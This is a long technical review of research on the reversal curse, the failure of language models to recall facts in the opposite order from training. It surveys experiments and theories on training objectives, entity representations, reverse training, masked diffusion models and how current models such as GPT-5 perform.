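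A model that predicts in every direction might treat all relations as symmetric and infer from "Alice likes Bob" that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested for this with chains of three items, A, B and C, where B has a different neighbour on each side, so a model that ignored direction could not distinguish A from C when asked which item is on a given side of B. The model trained with random masking answered every question correctly in both directions.

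These experiments are good evidence that the training objective matters, but they don't establish the abstract's claim that the reversal curse is "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective". That claim would be true only if models trained to predict in one direction failed whatever their internal design.

### Word order or ignorance of inverse relations

To get from "A is the father of B" to "B is the son of A", a model must have learned that "son" is the inverse of "father" and must produce the names in the opposite order. It could fail at either step. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tried to separate these two causes by training GPT-2-type models from scratch on artificial text.

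The researchers generated the text from small knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link two things by a relation. Each graph had three invented people with jobs. One relation in each graph came from an inverse pair, such as father and son, and another was symmetric, such as friend. The training graphs gave every relation between people in both directions. Another 500 graphs, used for testing, gave only one direction. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions, using only the training graphs.

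Suppose a test graph contains "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the order of the names, since the model reads A and must give B. The question "Who is the father of B?" uses the relation from the text but reverses the order of the names. With 2,000 training graphs, accuracy peaked above 95 percent on the first type of question and at around 50 percent on the second.

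The models also did much worse in the reverse order on symmetric relations, about as badly as on inverse pairs. Getting from "A is the friend of B" to "B is the friend of A" doesn't require knowing an inverse word, so ignorance of inverse words would not explain this result. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the failure comes mainly from word order.

The symmetric relations are the strongest evidence here. The score above 95 percent is less convincing, because a model could ignore the word "son" and recall who came after A in the text. Models trained on 2,000 graphs did score near zero when the researchers put a new fact about unfamiliar people in the prompt and asked for its inverse.

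The 50 percent score also needs explaining, since Berglund and colleagues found almost no correct answers in reverse. The text was made up of short paragraphs with the sentences in random order, so B often appeared before A in the same paragraph, for instance in a sentence about B's job. A model that had learned only which three people belonged together could get half the answers right by guessing between the other two.

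The study also reports that the gap disappeared for job facts, whose training sentences sometimes put the job first and sometimes the person. But the question templates it lists for both directions, such as "What is the job of A?" and "A's job is what?", give the person and ask for the job, so equal scores on them are weak evidence about reversal.

The models learned inverse relations when they had enough examples. On the test with unfamiliar people in the prompt, accuracy for inverse pairs rose from near zero with 2,000 training graphs to 95 percent with 10,000. A pretrained GPT-2 model improved from 6 percent to 38 percent after further training on 30,000 graphs, and reached 99 percent with 50,000.

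### One person, two representations

The toy memory has two separate vectors for Barrington, one for reading the name and one for predicting it, and nothing connects them. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) propose that language models have a similar division. They suggest that a transformer represents an entity in its lower layers when reading it and in its upper layers when predicting it, and fails to connect the two representations. In cognitive science and neuroscience, the binding problem is the question of how a brain combines scattered information into one whole. For example, people who read about the city that held the 2024 Olympics and about the centre of the French Revolution connect both to Paris.

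They first removed names. Each person and each relation was a single unit with its own learned vector, so the model did not have to identify anyone from the pieces of a name. They used six pairs of inverse relations. One group of people appeared with facts in both directions, and another group, three-fifths as large, with facts in only one. They then trained ordinary GPT-2-type models to predict the second person in each fact and tested them on the missing reversals.

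The models succeeded. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second and so on, and averages the results. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.89 with 2,500 entities in the two-direction group, depending on the number of layers, and between 0.86 and 0.98 with 100,000. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wang and Sun report the best score on the test questions over a long training run, but guessing would score close to zero.

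This contradicts the failure that Zhu, Huang and colleagues found with single-token names, and neither paper explains the difference. Wang and Sun used thousands of entities rather than a few hundred tokens and trained for three million steps, which may have been enough for the models to learn a general rule. Even their one-layer models succeeded. The one-layer proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues treats the score for each ordered pair of tokens as a separate number to adjust, so it leaves out anything a model might gain from adjusting vectors shared across pairs.

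In the toy memory, using the same vectors for input and output could let training on a fact also teach its reverse. Suppose that training adjusts the vectors as well as the weights, and that the inverse relation has its own grid, W′. With separate input and output vectors, training on the pair A, B changes v(A) and u(B), apart from small adjustments to competing tokens. The reverse score, u(A) · W′ v(B), contains neither of them. If each token instead has one vector, e, for both roles, training changes e(A) and e(B). The reverse score is then e(A) · W′ e(B), which contains both. If the model has learned from other pairs that W′ undoes W, the reverse score rises by about η times the sum of the two vectors' squared lengths.

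Wang and Sun took the version with 50,000 entities in the two-direction group and gave every entity in both groups a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Each token appeared in the names of ten entities. Ordinary models got 0.0 percent of the reversals right. Using the same vectors for input and output tokens made no difference, probably because those vectors stand for pieces of names. The representation of a whole entity forms inside the network, in different layers for reading and for predicting.

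To test whether consistent representations would solve the problem, they built a model based on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder turns a name into a single vector. A predictor takes that vector and the relation, and predicts the answer's vector instead of its first token. Training moves the prediction towards the encoder's vector for the correct entity and away from its vectors for other entities in the same batch. A person therefore has the same vector whether they appear as the subject or the answer. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for different depths, averaged over three runs.

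| Encoder layers | Predictor equally deep | Predictor 3 times as deep | Predictor 6 times as deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.371 | 0.230 |

The model learned to reverse facts it had seen in only one order, although it still predicted only in the order of the training text. Deeper versions did worse. Wang and Sun attribute this to entanglement, in which similar names activate some of the same units, so an update for one person also affects another. In their calculation for a single layer, this side effect is proportional to the overlap between the two names' patterns of activity, much as it depends on v(A) · v(B) in the toy example. When 20 entities instead of 10 shared each part of a name, the scores of some deeper models fell almost to zero.

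Widening the layers from 768 to 1,280 numbers helped only a little. A memory layer, which here gave each name its own storage, helped much more. The wider encoder had nearly as many parameters (61.1 million against 61.4 million), so capacity did not explain the difference. Adding memory layers to an ordinary next-token model did not help it reverse facts. Separate storage was therefore useful only once each entity had a consistent representation.

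Wang and Sun also tried the design on arithmetic puzzles in which a model must work out unknown quantities from hundreds or thousands of stored sums. For example, "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" imply that Z equals 8, but storing that result requires a step from the value back to the name. They report that their model did better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in the prompt. The comparison used only 20 puzzles of each size, and they had trained their model specifically on this kind of problem.

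The design depends on the researchers supplying the location of each entity's name in the text. Its memory layer also assumes that every name refers to a different entity, so it would have trouble with synonyms. The researchers inferred from the success of this modified design that ordinary models have inconsistent representations. A more direct test would compare a language model's internal representations of a person as subject and as answer, and check whether the model reverses facts more often when the two are similar.

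These results and Kitouni and colleagues' experiments suggest that the reversal curse requires both one-directional training and separate representations of an entity in its two roles. Changing the training objective fixed much of the problem, and so did giving each entity a consistent representation while keeping one-directional prediction.

### What the explanations predict about scale

If the gradient account is the whole explanation, a larger model of the same kind should do no better at recalling facts in reverse. The typical overlap between random vectors shrinks as their number of dimensions grows, so a wider model has even less accidental connection between A and B. This is consistent with the results for GPT-3, which did not improve between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. More training text would help only with facts that it states in the other order.

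The factorization account leads to the same prediction, because a larger model trained on next tokens still learns only one factorization. Kitouni and colleagues state that scale cannot solve the problem, but they give little direct evidence. On the Wikipedia facts, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B scored 21 percent forward and 5.2 percent in reverse after fine-tuning, and the reverse score was about the same as before fine-tuning. They compared it with 100-million-parameter models that had no earlier training, so size was not the only difference.

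More data should help if models failed because they didn't know inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found a sudden improvement, which shows that more data does teach those relations. But their results for symmetric relations suggest that a model would still have trouble with the order of the names.

The binding hypothesis predicts less uniform effects from scale. Adding entities generally improved reversal when each one had a single learned vector. Greater width helped the JEPA-based model slightly, but greater depth made it worse. Wang and Sun argue that the text used to train large models already contains more than enough examples of reversal, so the problem must be in the models' design. Berglund and colleagues are more open to the possibility that scale could help, since their sketch doesn't rule out a model that sees many facts in both orders and learns to store new ones symmetrically.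 Wang and Sun's ordinary transformers did something like this when each entity was a single unit, but failed completely once the entities had names.

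## Training methods that let models reverse facts, and what the models then store

A model could answer questions about a fact in both directions if its training text stated the fact in both orders. Nobody can rewrite trillions of tokens by hand, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to train models in both directions. Some methods change the training text, and others change what the model has to predict. Several work well on tests where models trained the ordinary way score zero. How the methods work matters to the dispute about scaling, because a model can answer correctly without having learned that one direction of a fact implies the other.

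### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues, who work at Meta, reverse the text with a program. The model trains on every text twice, once as written and once reversed, and predicts the next token in both. Take the sentence "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The main kinds of reversal turn it into:

- **Word reversal:** "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise"
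- **Entity-preserving reversal:** "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise"
- **Random segment reversal:** "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / in Syracuse / was born / Cruise", where each slash stands for a special marker and the cuts fall in new places each time the text comes up

In all three, the model must predict "Cruise" from a text that begins with his mother's name. Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text, which is ungrammatical, to a second language. A model can easily distinguish it from normal text, so training on it does little harm to the model's ordinary writing.

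The word order inside names matters. In one experiment, the researchers paired invented names made of two, three or five code words. The training data included every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse, and the test covered the remaining reversed pairs.

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
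| Entity-preserving reversal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random segments of up to 2 words | 100.0% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Word reversal teaches the model to write "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which helps little when the answer must be "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Random segments work when they are long enough to hold a whole name. Golovneva and colleagues conclude from the zeros in the first row that scaling alone is unlikely to solve the task. A toy dataset is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since Wang and Sun's ordinary transformers did reverse facts when each entity was a single unit.

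Golovneva and colleagues then used Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of invented people. When the question supplied all six facts about a person, models trained with entity-preserving reversal produced the full name 99.0 percent of the time, and models trained with random-segment reversal did so 99.8 percent of the time, compared with zero for ordinary training. But when the question gave only the birth date, accuracy stayed near zero with every method. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other facts, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Reversal added only one more fixed order, and the models still failed on questions that matched neither order.

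The gains were smaller with real facts. The researchers pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters. One trained on a trillion tokens in both directions, and another used the same amount of computation to train on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. Each model had ten tries per question to name the celebrity child of a given parent. The ordinary model answered 3.9 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reverse-trained model answered 10.4 percent. Both scores are low because the models were small and were not fine-tuned for the task.

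Reverse training worked much better on new facts added by fine-tuning. When a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on invented celebrities, random-segment reversal raised its score from 0 to 99.0 percent on naming a person from a description. When the model learned the description first and had to reproduce it from the name, its score rose from 4.0 to 70.0 percent.

Reverse training doubles the number of training tokens. On nine standard benchmarks, the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with random-segment reversal averaged 48.8 percent. An ordinary model averaged 47.5 percent after training on the same text once, and 49.4 percent after training on twice as much text, which took as much computation as reverse training. Reverse training therefore helps a developer who is short of text, but one who is short of computation would do slightly better with ordinary training on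 more text.

### Having the model write the reversals

A language model can usually reverse a fact that is in its prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues used this ability to prepare training data. Before fine-tuning, they gave a model each training sentence and asked it to list what followed from it. The prompt included worked examples, one of which shows that if trillips are taller than zax, then zax are shorter than trillips. In a second procedure, the researchers put the whole dataset in the prompt and asked what followed from one document given the others. They then added the model's answers to the fine-tuning data.

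On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, this raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash from almost zero to about the level it reached with all the facts in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues also tried other kinds of inference:

- **Comparisons between nonsense things.** After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over ordinary fine-tuning here, and the added inferences again helped.
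- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp. Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions resemble simple word associations. Having the facts in the prompt helped much more, and fine-tuning with added inferences improved performance further.
- **A connected body of knowledge about categories.** Fine-tuning with added inferences often beat even having the facts in the prompt. But when the training text said nothing about a category except which larger category it belonged to, questions about it remained hard for every method.

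Unlike mechanical reversal, this method produces readable sentences with the correct inverse relation. It takes extra computation, because a model has to process and generate a lot of text before fine-tuning starts, and it depends on that model drawing correct inferences. Lampinen and colleagues ran their main experiments on only one model, but they argue that the result is likely to hold for others, based on earlier research.

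They compare the method to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls learning by thinking, in which a person gains usable knowledge by working through what they already know. The comparison fits the system as a whole, because no human supplied the reversed facts. But the model reverses the facts while they are in its prompt, before fine-tuning begins. The fine-tuning text therefore already contains "zax are shorter than trillips", and the weights store that sentence in the usual one-directional way.

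### The Identity Bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, claim to do without reversed training text altogether. Suppose that Alice's husband is Bob. Their recipe has three kinds of training question:

1. "The name of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Bob", repeated six times
2. "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice"
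3. "The name of Bob is?", with the answer "Bob"

The test question is "The wife of Bob is?" Alice's name never comes after Bob's in any training text. The second and third questions, called the identity bridge, each ask about a person and have that same person as the answer, so they add no information about who is married to whom.

Such empty statements can help because many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others. When a layer's weight matrix is the product of two smaller trainable matrices, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size that is lower when its rows resemble one another.

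A grid for a single couple is enough to show the idea:

| Name in the question | Weight for answering "Alice" | Weight for answering "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f | l |
| Bob | g | m |

The forward fact requires *l* to be at least 1. The reverse fact would be stored in *g*, which no training question mentions. For a grid of this size, the nuclear norm is

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

If the model trains only on the forward fact, *f* and *m* can be 0 and *l* is 1. The norm is then 1 + |*g*|, which is smallest when *g* is 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. The identity bridge also requires *f* and *m* to be at least 1. When *f*, *m* and *l* are all 1, the norm is √5 (about 2.24) if *g* is 0 and 2 if *g* is 1, so the solution with the smallest norm now includes the reverse fact.

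With *g* and *m* both at 1, the name Bob supports the answers "Alice" and "Bob" equally, so the choice between them depends on the word "wife". Ma and colleagues' proof assumes that the model already represents the two relations as inverses, with "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". Training on the forward facts makes "husband" favour the husbands' names, so "wife" favours the wives' names. The researchers regard this assumption as an idealized version of what models learn in pretraining.

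This result doesn't conflict with Zhu, Huang and colleagues' proof about one-layer transformers, because the proof assumes training data without an identity bridge and treats the weights as a single matrix rather than the product of two.

Ma and colleagues tested the recipe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, using 100 invented couples. It answered nearly 50 percent of the reversed questions, against zero after training on the forward facts alone. The results for parents and children were similar. The success was sensitive to details, however:

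- **Wording.** The more obvious bridge sentence, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work at all. The model instead learned to copy the name in the question, and in about 60 percent of cases it said that Bob's wife was Bob.
- **Length of names.** Accuracy was close to 100 percent when the names were single tokens such as "34", but only 10 percent for names of three tokens, such as "Catalina". Wang and Sun also found that names made of several tokens cause trouble.
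- **Weight decay.** This setting controls how strongly training shrinks the weights. Accuracy was 12 percent at a setting of 0.15, 55 percent at 0.30 and 33 percent at 0.45.

The recipe takes little work for a small set of facts, since each couple needs only eight short questions, but someone has to know the inverse of each relation to write them. It also gives the model more help than the phrase "no reversed data" suggests, because the second kind of question makes the model produce Alice's name in answer to a question about a wife, which ordinary training on the forward fact never does.

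### Filling in blanks

Bidirectional training changes the objective so that a model must also predict earlier words from later ones. Kitouni and colleagues did this with small models by hiding random tokens. Two methods now apply this idea to larger language models.

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, adapted masked training for ordinary autoregressive models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) describe the method, called masked fine-tuning, in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Each training example contains the same passage twice, first with some tokens blanked out and then complete. The first copy might be "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and the second "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model is trained to predict the next token only in the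 second copy, so to predict "Daphne" at its beginning, the model must use the film's title from the first copy. The share of blanked tokens varies at random between 5 and 95 percent. The method needs no change to the model's design, but it roughly doubles the length of each example.

The other approach is to train a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in blanks. During training, a program picks a random proportion between 0 and 1 and blanks out about that share of the tokens in a text. The model predicts the missing tokens from the remaining ones on both sides of each blank. To write an answer, the model starts from a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps its most confident predictions, turns the rest back into blanks and predicts those again, repeating this until no blanks are left. Zhu, Liu and colleagues built a small model that writes its answers this way,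 in blocks of four tokens.

The best-known masked diffusion model is LLaDA, which Shen Nie and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it as a model with 8 billion parameters that went through the usual pretraining and fine-tuning, and says such models improve with scale along a power law, as autoregressive models do. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) extends the approach to 100 billion parameters. The main drawback is that when training uses each text only once, a masked diffusion model can need up to 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive one to reach the same loss. Masked diffusion models have the advantage when text is scarce and training repeats it many times.

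In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream on facts in one direction and compared them with three autoregressive models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the reverse direction. T-REx is a collection of facts that link a thing to a description by a named relation.

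| Fine-tuning data | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Child, then parent | 43.7 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| T-REx | 81.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The autoregressive models had learned the facts. Qwen 3.5, for example, correctly answered at least 99 percent of the forward questions in all three tests. Jeon and colleagues included it to see whether a reasoning model would avoid the problem, but they limited every answer to 32 tokens, which is too short for a long chain of thought. The five models also differ in their pretraining, so the table alone can't show that masking made the difference. Dream began as an autoregressive model, which may be why its results vary more than LLaDA's.

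Jeon and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one-layer masked diffusion and autoregressive models from scratch on ten-token sequences, always with the pair of interest in the same order. Both kinds of model answered more than 99 percent of forward questions correctly. On reverse questions, the masked diffusion model scored 43.1 percent and the autoregressive model scored 0.

### Why learning from one word order helps with the other

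This advantage is usually explained by the fact that masked diffusion models see text on both sides of a blank. Jeon and colleagues point out that this explanation is incomplete. Blanking out A in "A is B" teaches the model to predict A when B is on the right, but the reverse question, "B is ____", has B on the left. Training on the first task doesn't necessarily improve the second.

They explain the link with a one-layer model. When the model fills a blank at position *i*, a token B at position *j* adds this amount to the score of A:

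α(*i*, *j*) × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored weight for how strongly B suggests A. The attention weight α(*i*, *j*) is the share of the blank's attention that goes to position *j*. In most current language models, a word's position affects only the attention weight, so Y(A, B) is the same wherever B appears, and both word orders use it.

When training blanks out A and leaves B visible, each step of size η raises Y(A, B) by at least η × α × (1 − p), where *p* is the probability the model gave to A before the step. If α is 0.4 and *p* is 0.1, the increase is at least 0.36η. The model uses the same Y(A, B) to answer the reverse question, so the step helps there too, as long as the blank also attends to B when B is on the left. Next-token training on the same sentence raises only Y(B, A), as in the toy memory.

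The attention part of the argument is less certain. Under some idealized assumptions, Jeon and colleagues prove that a blank's attention scores for B in the two orders tend to rise and fall together. For the most common way of encoding position, called RoPE, the correlation should average at least 0.34 at distances of up to 50 tokens. They also tested the explanation by changing only the position encoding of their one-layer model, again on sequences of ten tokens:

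| How the model encodes position | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Added to each token's vector, so that the stored weight depends on position | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE, which rotates the vectors used to compute attention | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi, which only adds a distance-based term to the attention score | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The theory predicts this order, and the training objective was the same in each case. This is good evidence that masking alone doesn't determine how well a model reverses facts. In LLaDA, the probability of the correct reverse answer also rose steadily during fine-tuning on forward facts, although it stayed below the forward probability.

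The theory covers only one layer and the immediate effect of small training steps. It doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or what would stop the model from reversing a relation that shouldn't be reversed. It also leaves Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) as two separate weights. Masking trains both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. On this account, each weight works in either word order, but the model still stores the fact twice.

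### One fact or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether a model trained with masking stores one fact that it can use in both directions or a separate fact for each direction. They call the entity that comes first in the training sentence the source and the other the target. A reverse question gives the target and asks for the source. In each dataset, some facts appeared in both directions so that a model could learn that the relations were reversible. The test facts appeared only in the forward direction.

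For the tests in natural language, they used masking to fine-tune BERT-Large and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. BERT-Large is an older model with 340 million parameters that learns by filling in blanks. Gemma 3 is an autoregressive model from Google, which they trained with Pan and colleagues' method. For the simplest test, with facts of only three tokens, they trained small models from scratch. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero throughout.

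| Test | BERT-style masking | Autoregressive model with masking | Either method, if training never blanks the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

BERT's lead over Gemma on the celebrities shows that a model less than a tenth the size can do much better at reversing facts if it learns in a suitable way. It doesn't establish that BERT's kind of masking is better, because the two models also differ in design, size and pretraining.

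The last column is the most informative. In that experiment, training still blanked out the relation and the target, but never the source. The models could see the source and target together in every sentence, and BERT could read in both directions, yet they never gave a correct reverse answer. To answer in reverse, a model must have had to predict the source at some point in training, beyond seeing it alongside the target.

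When the researchers trained a BERT-style model without ever blanking out the target, it could not produce the target even for forward questions, which follow the order of the training sentences. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in masked diffusion models. Developers normally fine-tune these models by blanking out only the responses, and the models then fail to fill in missing parts of a prompt, although their design allows it. Blanking out the prompts as well during fine-tuning restored the ability.

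Models had to be trained to predict the source in order to reverse facts, but this was not always enough. With three-token facts, the autoregressive model had some success whenever training included examples with the source blanked out. The BERT-style model succeeded reliably only if training blanked out both the source and the target.

These successes came from keeping track of who stood in which relation to whom, not just from learning that femp and glon go together. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by training models on "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then giving them "glon are more dangerous than ____". A model that had learned only that the two words go together would fill the blank with "femp", but the models never did. The same test on the three-token facts also found no errors of this kind.

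The researchers then recorded the activity of the models' feed-forward layers just before the models answered, for 20 facts and their reversals, and measured how far apart the patterns were. If a model stored each fact once, the patterns for a fact and its reversal should be closer together than the patterns for unrelated facts. Under both training methods, the patterns for a fact and its reversal were far apart. Some distance is unavoidable because the model is about to produce a different name in each case, so the comparison with unrelated facts is more informative than the distance itself. In the BERT-style model, a fact and its reversal were about as far apart as unrelated facts.

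Two patterns could be far apart and still be connected by a regular rule. In some older language models, for example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "king" is about the same as the difference between those for "woman" and "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a similarly consistent difference between each fact and its reversal. They subtracted the pattern for the reversed fact from the pattern for the original, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two kinds of difference.

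For the autoregressive model with masking, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the BERT-style model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. It did not find a recognizable step for reversing a fact in either model. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe can find only linear structure, so the models might still connect the two directions by a nonlinear rule. The sample is also small, at twenty facts, and the two analyses disagree about the details. The distances suggest that the autoregressive model groups facts more tightly by their source, while the researchers concluded from the probe that the BERT-style model does. The evidence that the models store each fact as two entries is strongest where it agrees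 with their behaviour, since they needed to practise predicting the source and a model that stored each fact once should not have.

Critics who cited the reversal curse expected a model trained on a fact in one direction to infer the reverse. A model that can't make this inference can still give the right reverse answer if it was trained on the fact in both directions. Reverse training presents each text in two orders, and Lampinen and colleagues' method adds a reversed sentence. Masking trains both directions from a single sentence by making the model predict each name from the other.

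Masked training involves some generalization. The test facts never appeared in reversed sentences, so the models had to transfer what they learned from one sentence form to another and use the correct inverse relation. But they had already been trained on the step from target to source, which critics said a model should be able to infer. The Identity Bridge comes closest to answering this objection, because none of its training questions leads from Bob to Alice, but it needs extra questions for every couple and works only about half the time with ordinary names.

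## Whether current models still fail to reverse and combine learned facts

Current language models still recall facts less reliably in reverse order. When a model must answer immediately from its weights, it almost always fails to reverse newly fine-tuned facts, but the problem is much milder for facts from pretraining. Writing a chain of thought first reduces the problem, and it largely disappears when the prompt contains a document that states the fact, such as one retrieved by a search engine.

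The newest systematic test of reverse recall dates from February 2026 and includes OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. No comparable test appears to cover the flagship models released later in 2026.

### The Tom Cruise question

The best-known example, in which GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, can no longer show whether current models can reverse facts. Berglund and colleagues published it in 2023, and their post about the paper includes the question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" A model trained on web pages from after September 2023 has probably seen Pfeiffer's name followed by Cruise's, the same order as in the question, so a right answer is no evidence that it can reverse anything.

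Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, affects every real pair that researchers have printed as an example. A useful retest therefore needs either new facts or a large number of facts that nobody has singled out.

### Answering at once from memory

Recent models still fail to reverse invented facts learned through fine-tuning. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then asked it to name people from their descriptions. Without written reasoning, the model failed completely, even with 16 attempts per question. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 answered at most 3 percent of reversed questions correctly.

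Tests on facts from pretraining give a milder result. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things. The direct question gives the one the article mentions first and requires the other as the answer, and the reverse question swaps them. If an article says that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

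The researchers first checked whether a model had stored each fact. They gave it the article up to the point where the answer should appear and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. They then asked direct and reverse questions without the article. A model had eight attempts at each question and passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right. The scores below are for facts that GPT-5 had stored. The second-row scores are approximate because they come from adding the reported gains to the first-row scores.

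| GPT-5 | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 82.9% | 74% |
| With written reasoning | about 95% | about 93% |

Without written reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that failed completely on reversed facts after fine-tuning.

The difference between these two results probably comes from the training data. A well-known fact appears in many texts, and some of them will state it in the opposite order from the Wikipedia article. A co-author of the original paper made this point in the discussion below the post, and concluded that the reversal curse is probably not a big problem in practice. GPT-5's score of 74 percent therefore doesn't show that it can reverse facts, because many of the "reverse" questions may match the order of some other text. For the same reason, the gap is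 probably larger than nine points for facts the model has seen in only one order. These scores also can't be compared with GPT-4's 33 percent on the parents of celebrities, which came from different facts and scoring.

When Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and nine models did better on them. The researchers conclude that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model that stored it in only one direction could also pass this test, because the options include the answer it would normally have to produce. Once "Oasis" is in the prompt, the model can follow the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned.

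In the same study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not reliably answer all four questions (two direct and two reverse) on roughly a quarter to a third of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, increasing model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts not stored from 85 to 23 percent, while the share stored but not recalled rose to as much as 40 percent. Part of that rise is unavoidable because the smallest model had stored only 15 percent of the facts, so the share it stored but could not recall could not exceed 15 percent. Still, the figures support the conclusion that a larger model can store many more facts and be unable to recall many of them.

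### Getting round the failure by listing candidates

Written reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which almost closed the gap. A model can get this benefit without learning to reverse anything. Suppose that it has to name the child of a certain woman and has only ever seen the child's name first. It can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the name of someone who might be the child.
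2. Recall that person's mother, which is a forward question.
3. Compare her name with the name in the prompt.
4. If they match, give the answer. Otherwise, try another person.

Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason in this way. A second model wrote a few examples of suitable reasoning, and reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers. The test covered 30 invented people whose descriptions had never come before their names in training. In one successful attempt, the model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond designed a floating city and that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and rejected both. It went through more than fifteen people this way, returning to two it had already ruled out.

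This raised accuracy well above chance, but the model was still usually wrong on a single attempt and did much better when all the facts were in its prompt. The setup also made the search easier than usual. The dataset contained only 120 names, and the researchers had trained the model to produce a random one on request so that every name had some chance of coming up.

The method breaks down when the right name never comes up. More attempts can't help if the model has almost no chance of thinking of the person, which is likely for someone obscure. It also breaks down when there are too many candidates, because each check can go wrong. Suppose that a model goes through *N* candidates in random order without repeats and stops at the first match. It recognizes the right person with probability *a* and wrongly accepts any other person with probability *f*. Its chance of giving the right answer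 is

P = *a* × [1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*] / (*N* × *f*)

If *a* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.01, the model succeeds 82 percent of the time with 30 candidates but less than 10 percent with 1,000. At about 20 words per candidate, the longer search could also take 20,000 words.

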